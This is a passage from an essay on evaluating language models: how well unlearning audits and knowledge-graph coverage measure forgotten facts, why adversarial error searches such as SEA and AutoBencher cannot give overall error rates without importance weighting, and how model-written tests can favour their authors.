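A model may match some answers without remembering the books, and unlearning would not remove those matches. The tables don't show how common they are, because they include no model that never saw the texts. But the most thorough method left matches on only 1.3% of the questions, so the rate without any memory of the books is probably no higher. Subtracting 1.3 points from the gradient ascent figures gives a reduction of 38%, still half of what MUSE suggested.

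The count by meaning is harder to trust. By that count, the same thorough method raised the share of remembered answers on MUSE from 15% to 34% but halved it on the larger set. In a manual check, only 61% of the triples from the books were accurate, and 84% of the reference answers agreed with the text. Each triple produced about four questions, so the 1,435 answers may represent only a few hundred separate facts.

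A follow-up by Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *From Chaos to Clarity*, reported the same counts and measured how much of the knowledge graph MUSE covers. It counted a triple as covered if both entities matched entities in MUSE's questions. By this measure, MUSE covered 7.1% of the triples from the books and 0.8% of those from the news. The first figure is generous, since it counts 2,922 triples as covered by 100 questions, or about 29 per question. Low coverage would not be a problem if the questions were a random sample, but the results for gradient ascent suggest they were not representative.

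A list of every triple can still miss knowledge that depends on wording or inference. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models with wordings that were not used in the unlearning. For methods such as gradient ascent, 77 to 87% of the models still held the facts. Adding facts to the list would not reveal this unexpressed knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can use related facts it still holds to infer one that seems to be gone. *GONE* (2026) tests for this with questions built from Wikidata that require several steps or reverse a relation.

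Unlearning can also remove too much. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) studied methods that had reportedly left scores on benchmarks such as MMLU almost unchanged. They generated harmless questions from keywords in the forgotten material. For example, if that material explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Unlearned models gave extremely poor answers, often incomplete or gibberish, to 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. The fixed benchmarks had missed this loss of knowledge.

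### Why an error search cannot give an overall score

For a second set of questions, on broader topics, Ko and colleagues reported a failure rate of up to 98.7%. They trained a question-writing model with rewards for making the unlearned model fail, then kept only the questions that earned the highest reward. The figure therefore mainly confirms that the search worked, not that unlearning destroyed 98.7% of the model's other knowledge.

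SEA's 38% has the same limitation. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 questions, 100 of them on a topic where a model is weak. The model gets 55% of those wrong and 5% of the other 900, so its overall error rate is 10%. A search that draws 80 of its 100 questions from the weak topic will find about 44 errors there and one elsewhere, an error rate of 45%.

Weights can correct for this if the researcher knows each question's chance of selection. *ProEval* (2026) describes the standard method, which estimates the overall error rate as

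(1/*M*) × Σ *e*/(*Nq*),

where *M* is the number of questions asked, *N* is the number in the collection, *q* is a question's chance of selection on each draw, and *e* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the example, *q* is 0.8/100 for a question on the weak topic and 0.2/900 for any other. Each error on the weak topic therefore counts as 0.125 and each other error as 4.5. The estimate is (44 × 0.125 + 4.5) / 100 = 10%, the correct figure. It is also fragile, since a second error outside the weak topic would raise it to 14.5%.

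*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related correction for sampling without replacement. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) presents an unbiased method that beat uniform random sampling on several benchmarks. These methods select questions to make the estimate more precise, not to collect as many errors as possible.

Nobody can reweight SEA's results in this way, because at each step most of Wikipedia has no chance of being selected. AutoBencher has no known selection probabilities either, because GPT-4 Turbo proposes the topics. A researcher who wants both a list of weaknesses and an overall score could reserve part of the budget for random questions and calculate the score from those alone.

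Searching for questions that models get wrong also favours faulty questions, as difficulty filters do in hand-made benchmarks. Human checks found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions. For SEA, five students checked 1,000 questions and found every answer correct according to its source paragraph.

### The question writer's habits

A test written by a model may favor that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation and then grade all three models' translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. When a separate program did the grading, the advantage from writing the texts was smaller, between 0.09 and 0.24 places in a ranking of three. The texts also resembled one another despite instructions to vary them.

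The effect was strongest in languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, so it may be much weaker for English questions based on Wikipedia. *Silencer* (2025) did find self-bias when it compared generated questions and answers with the human-made benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. But in AutoBencher, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on questions GPT-4 Turbo had written. Li and colleagues also had people write questions on the topics the program found, and these too were harder and more novel than the existing human-made benchmarks. The choice of topic therefore seems to explain the unusual rankings better than GPT-4 Turbo's style.

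But Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo, too, tended to propose well-known topics, much as Tversky and Kahneman's listeners remembered the famous names. Telling it how the tested model had done on earlier topics raised the difficulty of the economics questions from 21% to 32%, though the program still could not test a topic that GPT-4 Turbo never proposed.

### The documents behind the questions

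SEA doesn't need a model to generate topics, but its results depend on which paragraphs it starts with, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the first 40 paragraphs reveals a weakness in the history of chess, for example, the search may never reach that topic. SEA samples only from English Wikipedia, and AutoBencher's range is narrower because it keeps only topics with popular articles. Neither could have generated questions about most of the obscure entities found by crawling GPT models.

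Both programs also search Wikipedia for facts that a model gets wrong, but they were not designed to find what the model knows beyond Wikipedia, which is the larger part of the problem Hu and colleagues described.

The knowledge-graph audit comes closest to removing availability bias, because it is meant to test knowledge of particular texts and includes a question about every triple extracted from them. But the extraction program found only about two triples per passage. A character's motives or the order of events in a scene may not fit into a triple, in which case the audit has no question about them.
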